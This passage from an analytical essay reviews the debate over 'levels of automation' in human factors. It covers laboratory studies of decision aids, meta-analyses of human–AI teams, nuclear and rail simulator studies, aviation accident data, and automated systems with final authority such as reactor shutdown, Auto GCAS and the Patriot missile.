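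Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that more detail would not help. In twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, including one with licensed nuclear operators, they had found human factors models of little use for predicting the results. They also distrusted the main meta-analysis supporting such predictions, because 14 of its 18 experiments used only students. They quoted a 1985 warning that methods for allocating functions needed large amounts of human performance data, which "do not now exist, and they probably never will". After more than 65 years, they suspected that the concept was at fault.

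They also cited several airlines that had told their pilots to think of cockpit automation as a simple ladder of levels. The airlines later dropped the policy because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other systems separately and in many combinations. They also described a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a software architect whose technical group had discussed levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody did.

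A show of hands at a workshop is weak evidence, and the airlines had trouble with a single scale, which Parasuraman and colleagues had already replaced with a level for each stage. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this defence. They argued that if researchers keep adding separate scales for each stage and system, and let the levels shift with circumstances, they will end up describing each case individually without being able to predict any. This seems to me the most serious objection, because refining the levels to fit complex work better also reduces the number of cases each prediction covers.

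Kaber had argued for keeping the levels anyway because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to give designers. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy, and that a theory can be wrong even if no one has a replacement.

Wickens defended the levels more modestly in the same issue, as did Mica Endsley, who had worked with Kaber on levels in the 1990s. They were responding to Kaber, so they did not answer Jamieson and Skraaning point by point. Wickens defends the trade-off that a higher degree of automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails. In a talk hosted by NASA, he argued that designers can reduce those problems through transparency, which means showing people what the automation is doing and why.

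According to Kaber, Endsley agreed that levels are useful but wanted a broader model in which the level is one of several design choices, along with the interface. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) presents that model and describes an "automation conundrum" in which the people overseeing a system become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over as the system becomes more automated and more reliable. If this is right, improving the automation will not remove the trade-off.

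To make a choice, however, designers need to know the size of a trade-off as well as its direction. Suppose a more automated pump saves an anaesthetist six seconds per dose compared with a simpler one, but adds 300 seconds to her work whenever it fails. If only her time matters, the more automated pump is better as long as it fails on fewer than about 2% of doses. If a failure adds 3,000 seconds, the limit drops to about 0.2%. Wickens's trade-off predicts both the saving and the loss, but designers would need trials of the pumps to measure them.

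Sheridan seems to have accepted a limited role for the levels. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote his 2018 explanation that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". This is hard to reconcile with the "objective basis" for design that he and his co-authors offered in 2000, unless the design guidance came entirely from the criteria and the levels only named the options.

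### What argument can settle

One counterexample is enough to show that a scale is incomplete, so we can establish without an experiment that the ten levels leave out machines that veto people, and that two designs at the same level can differ in important ways. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that one criticism Kaber collected is that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. If an anaesthetist lets a veto period run out and the dose harms the patient, the hospital and the courts have to decide separately who is responsible, because knowing that the system was at level six does not settle it.

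Experiments are needed to determine whether people's performance drops more after a failure when the degree of automation is higher, and the answer may differ between students doing a simple task and professionals doing a complex one. Jamieson and Skraaning can fairly say that the evidence from professionals was limited. But a few studies that find no trend cannot show that none exists, particularly if each compares only two or three designs.

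Resolving the dispute between levels and coactive design will also require data that is harder to collect. Researchers could give several teams the same brief for a pump, with half the teams starting from stages and levels and half from interdependence. They could then test all the pumps with the same anaesthetists, including during unexpected failures. Such a trial would measure how good the designs are, whereas most experiments on levels measure how people perform with designs the researchers have already chosen.

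## Laboratory experiments on information support and decision support

When a mistake would be serious, the four-stage model allows more automation for describing a situation than for recommending an action. Experimenters can test this difference by building two versions of the same aid, a status display that describes the situation and a command display that recommends what to do, and making both sometimes wrong.

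### Describing the problem or recommending the answer

Crocoll and Coury (1990) made an early comparison of this kind with a simulated air-defence task. People identified aircraft and decided whether to attack them, using an aid that gave an identification, a recommendation or both. All three versions helped when they were right. When the aid was wrong, people who saw only the recommendation did worse than people who saw only the identification. Someone told that an aircraft is hostile still has to decide whether to fire and may look again while deciding, but someone told to fire has little left to think about.

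Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two displays for pilots dealing with ice. The status display showed where the ice was, and the command display showed how to respond. Of the 27 commercial pilots in the study, nine used each display and nine had no aid. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require nearly opposite responses, because a pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall and raises it to recover from a tail stall. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. The displayed information was right 70% of the time.

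*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), a report co-written by Sarter on the wider project, found that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with correct information and 89% with wrong information. These figures combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder reported that wrong information hurt performance more with the command display, and also when pilots did not know the icing condition well.

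If the 70% applies to the approaches with ice, a pilot with an aid would stall about 39% of the time (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no aid, assuming pilots kept using it the same way as it improved. This casts doubt on the 70% threshold that Cardosi and colleagues proposed for recommendations in the FAA's standard.

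Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) note in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that the pilots erred mainly by following the aid when the aircraft's movement contradicted it. Real pilots have few other ways to check for ice. In a survey that Bragg and colleagues describe, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots relied mainly on looking for it, but a pilot cannot always see the tail.

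Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The project report added that a command display may be preferable in an emergency such as a stall, when the pilot has to respond at once, even if it sometimes leads the pilot to do the wrong thing. This resembles the four-stage model's exception for decisions that people have no time to make, although here the pilot still carries out the action.

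Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had eighteen people choose which friendly units should engage which enemy targets in a simulated military task. Participants had either information automation or one of three levels of decision automation, the highest of which recommended a single best choice. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. Correct advice made people faster, and wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than unaided ones. At 80% reliability, wrong advice reduced accuracy more with decision automation than with information automation. At 60%, the reduction was about the same for both, perhaps because people had seen the aid fail so often that they checked it whatever it displayed.

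In all three experiments the aid gave wrong advice while still running. Endsley and Kiris (1995) used a navigation task to study what happens when an aid stops working altogether. People made decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, at levels ranging from no help through recommending and acting with approval to full automation. After the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. People kept more situation awareness at the intermediate levels than under full automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness to a shift from active to passive processing, in which people take in the machine's answer without working the problem out. Human-factors researchers often cite this experiment when they recommend intermediate levels.

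The advice doesn't hold for every task. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found higher situation awareness and lower workload when the machine selected the option. Performance was worse when people and the machine generated the options together than when either did so alone.

### When the diagnosis itself is wrong

Manzey and colleagues tested both kinds of failure in one experiment. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, which could develop nine faults, such as a leaking valve. One group of 14 students worked without help, and three other groups of 14 each had a different aid. The first aid named the fault, the second also listed the actions needed, and the third also carried them out once the student approved.

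The next day the students worked through five 40-minute blocks. Everybody worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups used their aids in between. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got the nineteenth wrong. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was imperfect and that they should check it.

While the aids were right, the aided groups' rate of correct diagnoses rose from 81–86% to about 100%, and the unaided group reached 91%. Students whose aid also carried out the actions were the fastest, taking 21 seconds to order the right repair, compared with 28 seconds for the other two aided groups.

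All three aids then gave a wrong diagnosis. Six of the 14 students using the first aid followed it, as did seven using the second and five using the third. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. The aids' mistake was in information analysis, and it misled about as many students when the aid stopped at the diagnosis as when it went on to recommend or act. In groups this small, each student accounts for about seven percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the aids. The result is still evidence against treating information automation as the safe kind, and aids can also mislead by what they leave out.

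Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but they had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake. This is a problem for error trapping, because an audit that only logged whether hospital staff opened a patient's readings before approving a dose would miss this kind of mistake.

Performance suffered little when the students went back to manual work, and Manzey and colleagues call the signs of any loss weak. In the last block, the students who had carried out the actions themselves kept the oxygen level in range better than they had in the first, while those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), using a version of the same simulation, had found the opposite. Students whose aid acted unless they vetoed it coped better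 after a breakdown, apparently because they had spent longer checking its diagnoses. But the aids in that experiment also differed in how much time pressure they put on people, which makes the result hard to interpret.

### Pooling 18 experiments

In 2014 a group that included Manzey and Wickens pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They wanted to test what they called the lumberjack effect, in which a higher degree of automation helps more in routine work and hurts more when it fails, as a taller tree falls further. Jamieson and Skraaning distrusted this meta-analysis because most of its participants were students.

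A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, which measure how large a difference each experiment found. Few of the 18 articles reported effect sizes, so the group used rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, treating two conditions as tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It compares how often the more automated condition in each pair did better with how often it did worse, with an adjustment for ties. Tau is +1 if more automation always went with better performance and −1 if it always went with worse.

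The group averaged these correlations across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Experiments that showed the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 12 |
| Main task after return to manual | 9 | −0.34 | 5 |
| Other tasks, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 3 |
| Other tasks after return to manual | 3 | 0 | 0 |
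| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 |

The article's text gives the third figure as +0.03, which must be a misprint, because the experiments average +0.29.

The group wrote that the results confirmed the lumberjack effect "fairly conclusively". That is a fair description of the first row, but the evidence on failure is weaker. Only five of the nine experiments found that more automation made the return to manual work harder, and one found the reverse. The group also tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. That is legitimate when the prediction is made in advance, but testing in both directions, which is more usual, would double the probability of getting such a result by chance, from about 3% to 6% for return-to-manual performance and from about 5% to 10% for situation awareness.

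The nine experiments were not very independent either. Endsley, Kaber and their co-authors ran four of them, and four more used versions of the life-support simulation.

Rankings also discard the size of each effect, so designers can't use the correlations to estimate how much performance they would lose in a failure for a given gain in routine work. Rankings can also hide real effects, because a small experiment that misses statistical significance counts as a tie. The group thought they might have underestimated some trends for this reason.

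Even so, the results led the group to question the advice to choose intermediate levels. The group found no degree of automation below which designers could add help without adding risk. It recommended keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions when taking over after a failure is a serious concern.

### The supposed jump at the decision stage

The finding the group considered most interesting was that people seemed to become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine took over some of the work of choosing an action. In six of the experiments, some conditions supported only information and others also supported decisions or actions. Among these six, the group reported that the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with return-to-manual performance fell to −0.90. (The six routine scores in their table average +0.74.)

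Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. One of them, the experiment with 56 students, scored −0.82. Its three aids make three pairs. Students whose aid also carried out the actions did worse than those who received a recommendation and those who received only a diagnosis, who tied with each other. Two pairs in the harmful direction and one tie give a correlation of −2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or −0.82. The entire score therefore comes from the aid that carried out the actions, although the supposed boundary lies between the two groups that tied.

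In the other experiment, 32 engineering students used the same simulation in two sessions, one by day and one in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. The experiment compared an aid that only named the fault with one that also dealt with it after approval. A comparison of two aids can only score +1, 0 or −1, and this one scored −1. Nobody used an aid that stopped after recommending an action, so the experiment cannot show that the damage arises at the decision stage either.

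Both experiments are evidence that people take over less well after a machine has been acting for them, but neither shows that a recommendation causes the problem. The other seven experiments on return to manual work average only −0.17, which could easily be chance.

This matters because the four-stage model sets a low limit on automating risky decisions for two reasons. The first is that people follow bad recommendations, which the experiments on air defence, icing and targeting support. The second is that people who have not been making the decisions cannot take over when the machine fails. The laboratory evidence for this is thin at the step from diagnosis to recommendation, and somewhat better at the step where the machine begins to act. If the pattern from Berlin holds elsewhere, a hospital mainly worried about a pump breaking down should care more about whether the anaesthetist still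 gives the doses than about whether a program suggests them.

### Keeping a person as the decider

Most of these experimenters simulated an aid whose accuracy they could set. More recent studies often use real machine-learning systems and compare the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 74 such studies, on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

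The AI's help may still have been useful. Suppose an anaesthetist correctly identifies the cause of a pressure drop in 80% of cases and a program does so in 90%. If she gets 86% right with the program's help, it has improved her work, but the hospital would have got more correct answers by using the program alone. She wrongly overrules the program more often than she catches its mistakes, so accuracy is lost in the same way as when clerks change correct invoice decisions.

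Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people. A rule that a person should always make the final decision therefore lowers accuracy on the second kind of task, which becomes more common as AI systems improve. Giving people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output did not improve the combination's performance on average.

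Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies because they suspected that participants had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten of the studies had conditions where participants found out whether their answers were right. Berger and colleagues compared conditions with and without this feedback, measuring in standard deviations how far the human–AI combination performed above or below the better of the human or the AI alone.

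| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| With AI explanations | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. The evidence that feedback helps is weak overall but much stronger where people also received explanations. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. One plausible reason is that explanations sound convincing whether or not the AI is right, and people learn which ones to distrust only by seeing the outcomes. But no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the better results in studies with feedback may have some other cause.

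If the effect is real, it benefits some jobs more than others. An anaesthetist sees within minutes whether a patient's blood pressure has recovered, though not what another drug would have done, while a clerk who approves a false invoice may never learn that it was false.

These studies also provide little evidence about how much authority to give an AI. Berger and colleagues classified all 370 experimental conditions by level of automation. The system offered several solutions in 85 conditions and one solution in 283, and the person decided in all of these. In only two did the system act unless the person vetoed it. The studies can therefore show that a person who decides with an AI's advice often does worse than the AI alone, but they hardly test the levels in between.

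The studies' averages also treat all mistakes as equal, so they can't show whether keeping an anaesthetist in charge prevents the rare fatal ones.

### Rare failures, long service and skilled staff

Berger and colleagues found that the typical participant completed 30 trials, and that 332 of the 370 conditions involved a single session. Over 30 trials, an AI that is wrong 1% of the time would make no mistakes for about three-quarters of participants. To study how people handle mistakes, experimenters therefore have to make them common, as with the 30% error rate in the icing study, or stage a single one. But people who see many mistakes learn to check, and people who see one after an hour or two have had little time to become complacent. Neither group is in the position of a clerk who has approved 5,000 correct invoices and then receives a false one.

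In all 370 conditions, people did one task at a time in an artificial setting. Complacency arises partly because people have other things to do, and an anaesthetist who is clearing an airway has much less attention for a proposed dose. The older experiments were often better in this respect. Manzey and colleagues, for example, had students log carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to a signal about twice a minute while they dealt with faults. The 2014 group found no sign that the number of tasks changed the results, or that experts differed from students, but only three of their 18 experiments used experts, which is too few to settle whether the two groups differ.

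Testing students can also hide the loss of skill. The students in the Berlin experiment had learned the life-support system the day before and were still improving during the test, with or without an aid. Practice in the first block may have more than made up for any skill they lost in two hours of automation. An anaesthetist with 20 years' experience has far more skill to lose, and would lose it over months or years.

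## Simulator studies with professionals and reviews of accidents

Researchers still cite the 2014 meta-analysis as the main evidence for the lumberjack effect, as in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), but the meta-analysis included little work with experts. Simulator experiments with professionals have found few signs of the effect, although accident records seem to contain many.

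### A stuck valve in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear operators, using simulator sessions from 2002 that had not been planned for that purpose. Eight crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator, which models a whole power plant and its control room. They used a computerised procedure system, software that leads operators through a written procedure and can do some of the steps for them. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual.

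Each scenario began with a half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, which control the larger relief valves, and checked that every relief valve had shut. One stayed open. The procedure system could not continue because its next step required a closed valve. The right response was to shut a block valve coupled to the faulty one. Then came a disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, and finally an automatic reactor shutdown, both of which brought the relief system into action again. A crew that was slow to close the block valve risked losing coolant and letting the temperature fall too fast.

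If the lumberjack effect held, crews should have handled the valve worst at the highest degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found no reliable difference between the degrees in response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides from 2018, described three more studies. In one, at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, and the degree of automation made no difference to awareness, workload or how people handled failures. This is weak evidence about professionals. The participants were mostly engineers, they worked alone, and they could ignore the procedure system if they liked. The statistics imply that there were only six of them. (A later slide lists them as licensed operators.)

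In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with any failures. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators might have fallen out of the loop and asked process experts to examine the 17 most likely cases. They concluded that the expected losses of performance had not occurred.

The remaining study, from 1998, raised the more basic problem of how to determine the level of automation in a realistic scenario. Experts had sorted six such scenarios by level, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from simulator data. They counted automatic actions, added up their durations and subtracted the manual work, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula. Unlike a laboratory task, where the experimenter sets the level, a power plant has dozens of automatic devices that start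 and stop as the situation changes.

### Did the automation fail?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) gave five reasons for doubting the valve experiment. Three of the four researchers had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result. They argued that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve broke while the procedure system kept working. In a proper test, the system would become unavailable, recommend a wrong step or fail to mention a critical fault. They added that a working aid might well improve people's performance when they deal with a broken valve.

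Mica Endsley joined the dispute in 2024 and agreed with most of the critique but not this part, because many real automation failures begin with a fault in equipment the automation depends on. Jamieson and Skraaning had made the same case in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation safety events to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly.

Endsley is right that the valve is a fair test of taking over from automation that has stopped. If a pump is controlling a patient's blood pressure and the drug line comes loose, the anaesthetist has to take over, even if the pump's software is still working. But much of the laboratory evidence of harm comes from aids that gave wrong answers while appearing to work, as in the icing experiment. The procedure system stopped at the faulty step, which may even have helped the crew find the fault. The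 valve experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about following automation that is wrong.

### Awareness, opinions and eight crews

The awareness result depends on an unusual questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process parameters had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario people may have worked out what they had missed earlier.

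In their rejoinder to Endsley, the two researchers explained that the questionnaire grew out of an eye-tracking method. Scores from that method had correlated moderately with an established awareness test in two studies. They also pointed out that no awareness measure has been validated enough in process control. Both points are fair, but the correlations are evidence for the eye-tracking method and only weak evidence for the questionnaire.

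Awareness may still have risen. Endsley suggested that automation can free people's attention when they have nothing else to do, and there is some old evidence for this among pilots. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes a 1976 simulator study of seven pilots. When they flew by hand, they spent 73% of their time looking at the flight director, the display that guides steering. With the autopilot on, they spent 50% and looked at more of the other instruments. According to the rejoinder, the nuclear crews did have other things to do, since they were monitoring the plant and diagnosing several problems at once.

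The operators' ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. As automation increased, they reported worse cooperation with it and more out-of-the-loop problems. Leaving aside differences between individuals, the degree of automation accounted for 41% of the variation in the cooperation ratings and 20% in the out-of-the-loop ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. They later suggested that the operators might have answered this way because they disliked automation, found the system unfamiliar or had picked up the experimenters' expectations. Wickens and colleagues replied that these questions came closest to measuring what the model predicts.

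The ratings are hard to discount without also discounting the awareness result, because both come from questionnaires that the same operators filled in. According to the rejoinder, automation accounted for 30% of the variation in awareness, but that figure seems to come from a test for a steady upward trend. The formula that gives 41% and 20% for the ratings gives about 11% for awareness.

Measuring workload in only one way can also mislead. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (2025), people followed an emergency procedure with software that acted either when they approved or unless they objected. When the software acted unless they objected, they responded faster to a side task, which suggests they had attention to spare. But their own ratings and their heart rhythms suggested they were working harder.

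Another objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether better performance in ordinary work comes with worse performance during failures. The last objection is that it had only eight crews. With that number, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews, which is a very large effect.

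Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). After adding data from two more scenarios, they again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the power of this larger analysis at 94%, but power is calculated for an assumed effect size, so they could still have missed a smaller effect.

Endsley also doubted that the crews were surprised, because each met a stuck valve in all four scenarios and would have expected trouble after the first. The rejoinder answered that the solution was far from obvious, since some crews never found it and others found it late. This shows that the task was hard, but crews can struggle to fix even a fault they expect.

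The two sides also interpreted the lumberjack effect differently. Jamieson and Skraaning treated it as a universal prediction that a few good experiments can contradict, while Endsley treated it as a probability that depends on competing tasks, training, display design and many other factors. She noted that in three other experiments Jamieson and Skraaning had cited against the effect, people did somewhat worse with high automation when it was unreliable or the workload increased. None of these differences was significant (p = 0.07 to 0.16), and two of the experiments had very few participants.

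Endsley's version is more believable but less useful to designers. If a lack of effect can always be attributed to good displays or undivided attention, they can't use the model to predict what will happen with a particular pump. The valve experiment is enough to reject the rule that more automation always makes professionals worse at handling faults. But it had few crews, one type of fault and no surprise, so it can't show that any harm to their performance is small.

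### Signallers and pilots

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2015) compared three rail signalling systems that professionals already use. They recruited six signallers from a London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. In the manual condition, the signaller set every train's route. In the middle condition, the signaller could set up fixed paths that the system then applied to each arriving train. In the most automated condition, software used the timetable to choose routes and resolve conflicts between trains, which is a high level of decision automation.

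Each signaller worked on a training simulator for 30 minutes in each condition. Halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The simulator scored performance against the timetable, and signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale.

| Condition | Average score | Standard deviation of scores | Workload before closure | Workload after closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
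| Manual | 75.2% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Fixed paths | 81.8% | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Automatic route setting | 84.8% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

Signallers did better with both kinds of automation than with manual work. Automatic route setting gave the highest average score and the most consistent scores, though with six people the difference in consistency could be chance. Its average was not significantly higher than that of fixed paths, and two signallers did better with fixed paths. Balfe and colleagues concluded that a middle level might bring much of the benefit at lower cost.

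The closure doubled workload under automatic route setting, a steeper rise than in the other two conditions, but workload was still the lowest of the three. On average, signallers with this software spent about six minutes of every 15 sitting back and watching, compared with less than half a minute when they worked manually. After the closure they sat up and took over the trains near the platform while the software kept routing the rest. They also relied heavily on "reminders", safety markers that stop anyone from setting a route past a signal. The markers were not designed for controlling the software, but they let signallers overrule it in one place without switching it off.

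This is encouraging evidence for high decision automation, within limits. At every level, separate equipment called interlocking prevented two trains from entering the same section of track, so a bad routing decision would cause delay and not a collision. The four-stage model already allows a high level of automation for decisions like that. The researchers had no validated way to measure signallers' awareness. They also scored each half-hour session as a whole, so they could not tell how well signallers did in the period after the closure. The software never broke down, and the sessions were far shorter than a shift.

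A study of airline automation fits the laboratory pattern better. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025) compared fully automated cruise flight with flight in which the pilot had switched off automatic thrust control. With it off, pilots reacted faster, their brain activity suggested that they were less drowsy, and their workload did not rise significantly. Faster reactions should help in an emergency, but reaction time is only one part of recovering from a failure.

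### What accident files leave out

Endsley argued that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory, in accidents involving experienced people doing complex work. She classified 26 aviation events from Gawron's review. In 58% the crew had lost awareness or fallen out of the loop, in 27% they were confused about what the automation was doing, and in 36% they had trouble getting it to do what they wanted. Some events had more than one of these problems. The 36% figure must be slightly off, since nine of 26 events would be 35% and ten would be 38%.

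These percentages describe a list of examples, most of them compiled by a 1996 FAA team to illustrate human-factors problems in cockpits. Gawron added others from the agency's collection of lessons from accidents. Twenty-four of the 26 events happened between 1972 and 1996. Because people chose the cases to illustrate such problems, it is unsurprising that the problems are common among them. The list includes about seven events in which the crew recovered, such as a jumbo jet that went into a dive after its autopilot had masked the effects of an engine losing power. But it omits the far larger number of flights on which a pilot noticed a wrong setting, corrected it and landed normally.

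Accident reviews leave out the failures that people caught, which makes their percentages hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital's pumps fail in 200 operations. Anaesthetists catch the problem in 190, and patients are harmed in the other ten. Investigators study those ten and find that in six the anaesthetist had lost track of what the pump was doing. To tell whether losing track is dangerous, they would also need to know how often it happened in the 190 operations where the problem was caught.

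The accident file alone can't show whether lost awareness is linked to harm, because that depends on the 190 operations that nobody investigated. If anaesthetists had also lost track in 60% of those (114 operations), harm followed in 6 of 120 cases with lost awareness and 4 of 80 without, which is 5% either way. If they had lost track in only 10% (19 operations), the accident file would be the same, but harm followed in 6 of 25 cases with lost awareness (24%) and 4 of 175 without (about 2%).

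Accident files leave out failures that people caught. Voluntary reports include some of these, because pilots and controllers can report mistakes that ended harmlessly. Gawron recounts that the FAA team also analysed such reports and found that incorrect settings figured in 28% of them and lack of awareness of the automation's mode in only 6%. The team suspected that the second figure was low because people find it difficult to report what they did not notice. Voluntary reports therefore tend to leave out failures that nobody noticed. A later working group that advised the FAA on cockpit automation combined several sources of safety and operational data.

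The accident list shows that even trained crews fall out of the loop, sometimes fatally. Accident data could help resolve Jamieson and Skraaning's separate doubt, about whether the costs grow predictably with the degree of automation, only if investigators also knew how many hours crews had flown at each degree, how often the automation had failed and how often someone had caught the failure.

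## Machines with final authority: reactors, aircraft, missiles and cars

Some of the best-established automatic systems make dangerous decisions that a cautious organisation might leave to people until last. Nuclear plants shut down their reactors without human approval, and some fighter aircraft take control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Other machines with as much authority, including a missile battery and an airliner's flight-control system, have killed people they were meant to protect. The stakes were high in all these cases, so something else must explain the difference in outcomes.

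### Reactors that shut themselves down

A nuclear reactor's protection system compares readings such as pressure and temperature with fixed limits. When readings cross the limits, it inserts the control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects this shutdown to be automatic.

The NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft guide for plant designers, lets them leave some other protective actions to operators alone, but normally only if the operators would have 30 minutes to analyse the problem and respond. The four-stage model doesn't specify whose response time designers should plan for. The NRC allowed far more time than it takes to press a button because it planned for a crew that first has to work out what is happening.

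In the NRC's *Item B-17*, a review of which emergency actions to automate, staff assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. Nobody had measured these rates, and the staff thought their comparison of costs and benefits could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. Although the assumed rates made automatic controls up to 100 times more reliable than operators, the NRC eventually closed the question without requiring more automation, because plants had since improved their training, simulators and emergency procedures.

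Operators also back up the automatic shutdown. In February 1983 it failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and operators shut the reactor down by hand each time. Two circuit breakers that should have released the rods had not opened. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to poor maintenance, which had worn out the relays in both breakers. Under the 2008 draft, designers should accordingly minimize the equipment that manual and automatic shutdown share.

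The draft also lets operators start a shutdown at any time, but once one has begun it should run to the end unless their procedures call for them to intervene, for example after they have verified that the signal was false. This asymmetry suits the function because a needless shutdown mainly costs the plant some electricity sales, whereas failing to shut down when necessary can melt the core.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

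Pilots sometimes fly undamaged F-16s into the ground because they have fainted in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way is up or fixed their attention on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the company developed with the US Air Force and NASA, predicts collisions from the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map. If one is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, though the pilot can override it.

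Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The head of its Israeli branch said the system had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel would install it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is older. Lockheed Martin sells the system, but the saves are easier to believe than most safety claims. In one case, a student pilot had passed out and was heading for the ground when the system levelled the aircraft, and it is hard to see what else would have prevented the crash.

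The system is designed to wait until the last moment. Air Combat Command, which oversees the US Air Force's fighters, says it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Pilots therefore stay in control for as long as they could still avoid the collision themselves, and the machine takes over only after they have failed to act in time. An alarm at that point would be much less useful, because an unconscious or confused pilot would still have to carry out the recovery.

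Reactor shutdown and Auto GCAS both satisfy the four-stage model's exception for time. In both cases, failing to act when needed does enormous harm, while acting needlessly usually does little, so by Sheridan and Parasuraman's calculation such systems can be worth having despite many false alarms. The right response is also nearly always the same, so engineers could test the systems thoroughly before anybody depended on them. NASA's test centre began flying Auto GCAS on an F-16 in 2009, five years before it entered service.

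### Friendly aircraft classified as missiles

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and shoots some of them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the system had identified both planes as enemy missiles. Another battery locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery's radar.

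According to US Central Command, the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was faulty. Aviation Week reported that the command also found that the Patriot crew had fired within its rules, believing it was acting in self-defence. So the crew could have held its fire, but its evidence about the aircraft came largely through the system. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 seems to have had even less of a choice. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), it moved its launchers from standby to ready while the system was in automatic mode, and the system then fired.

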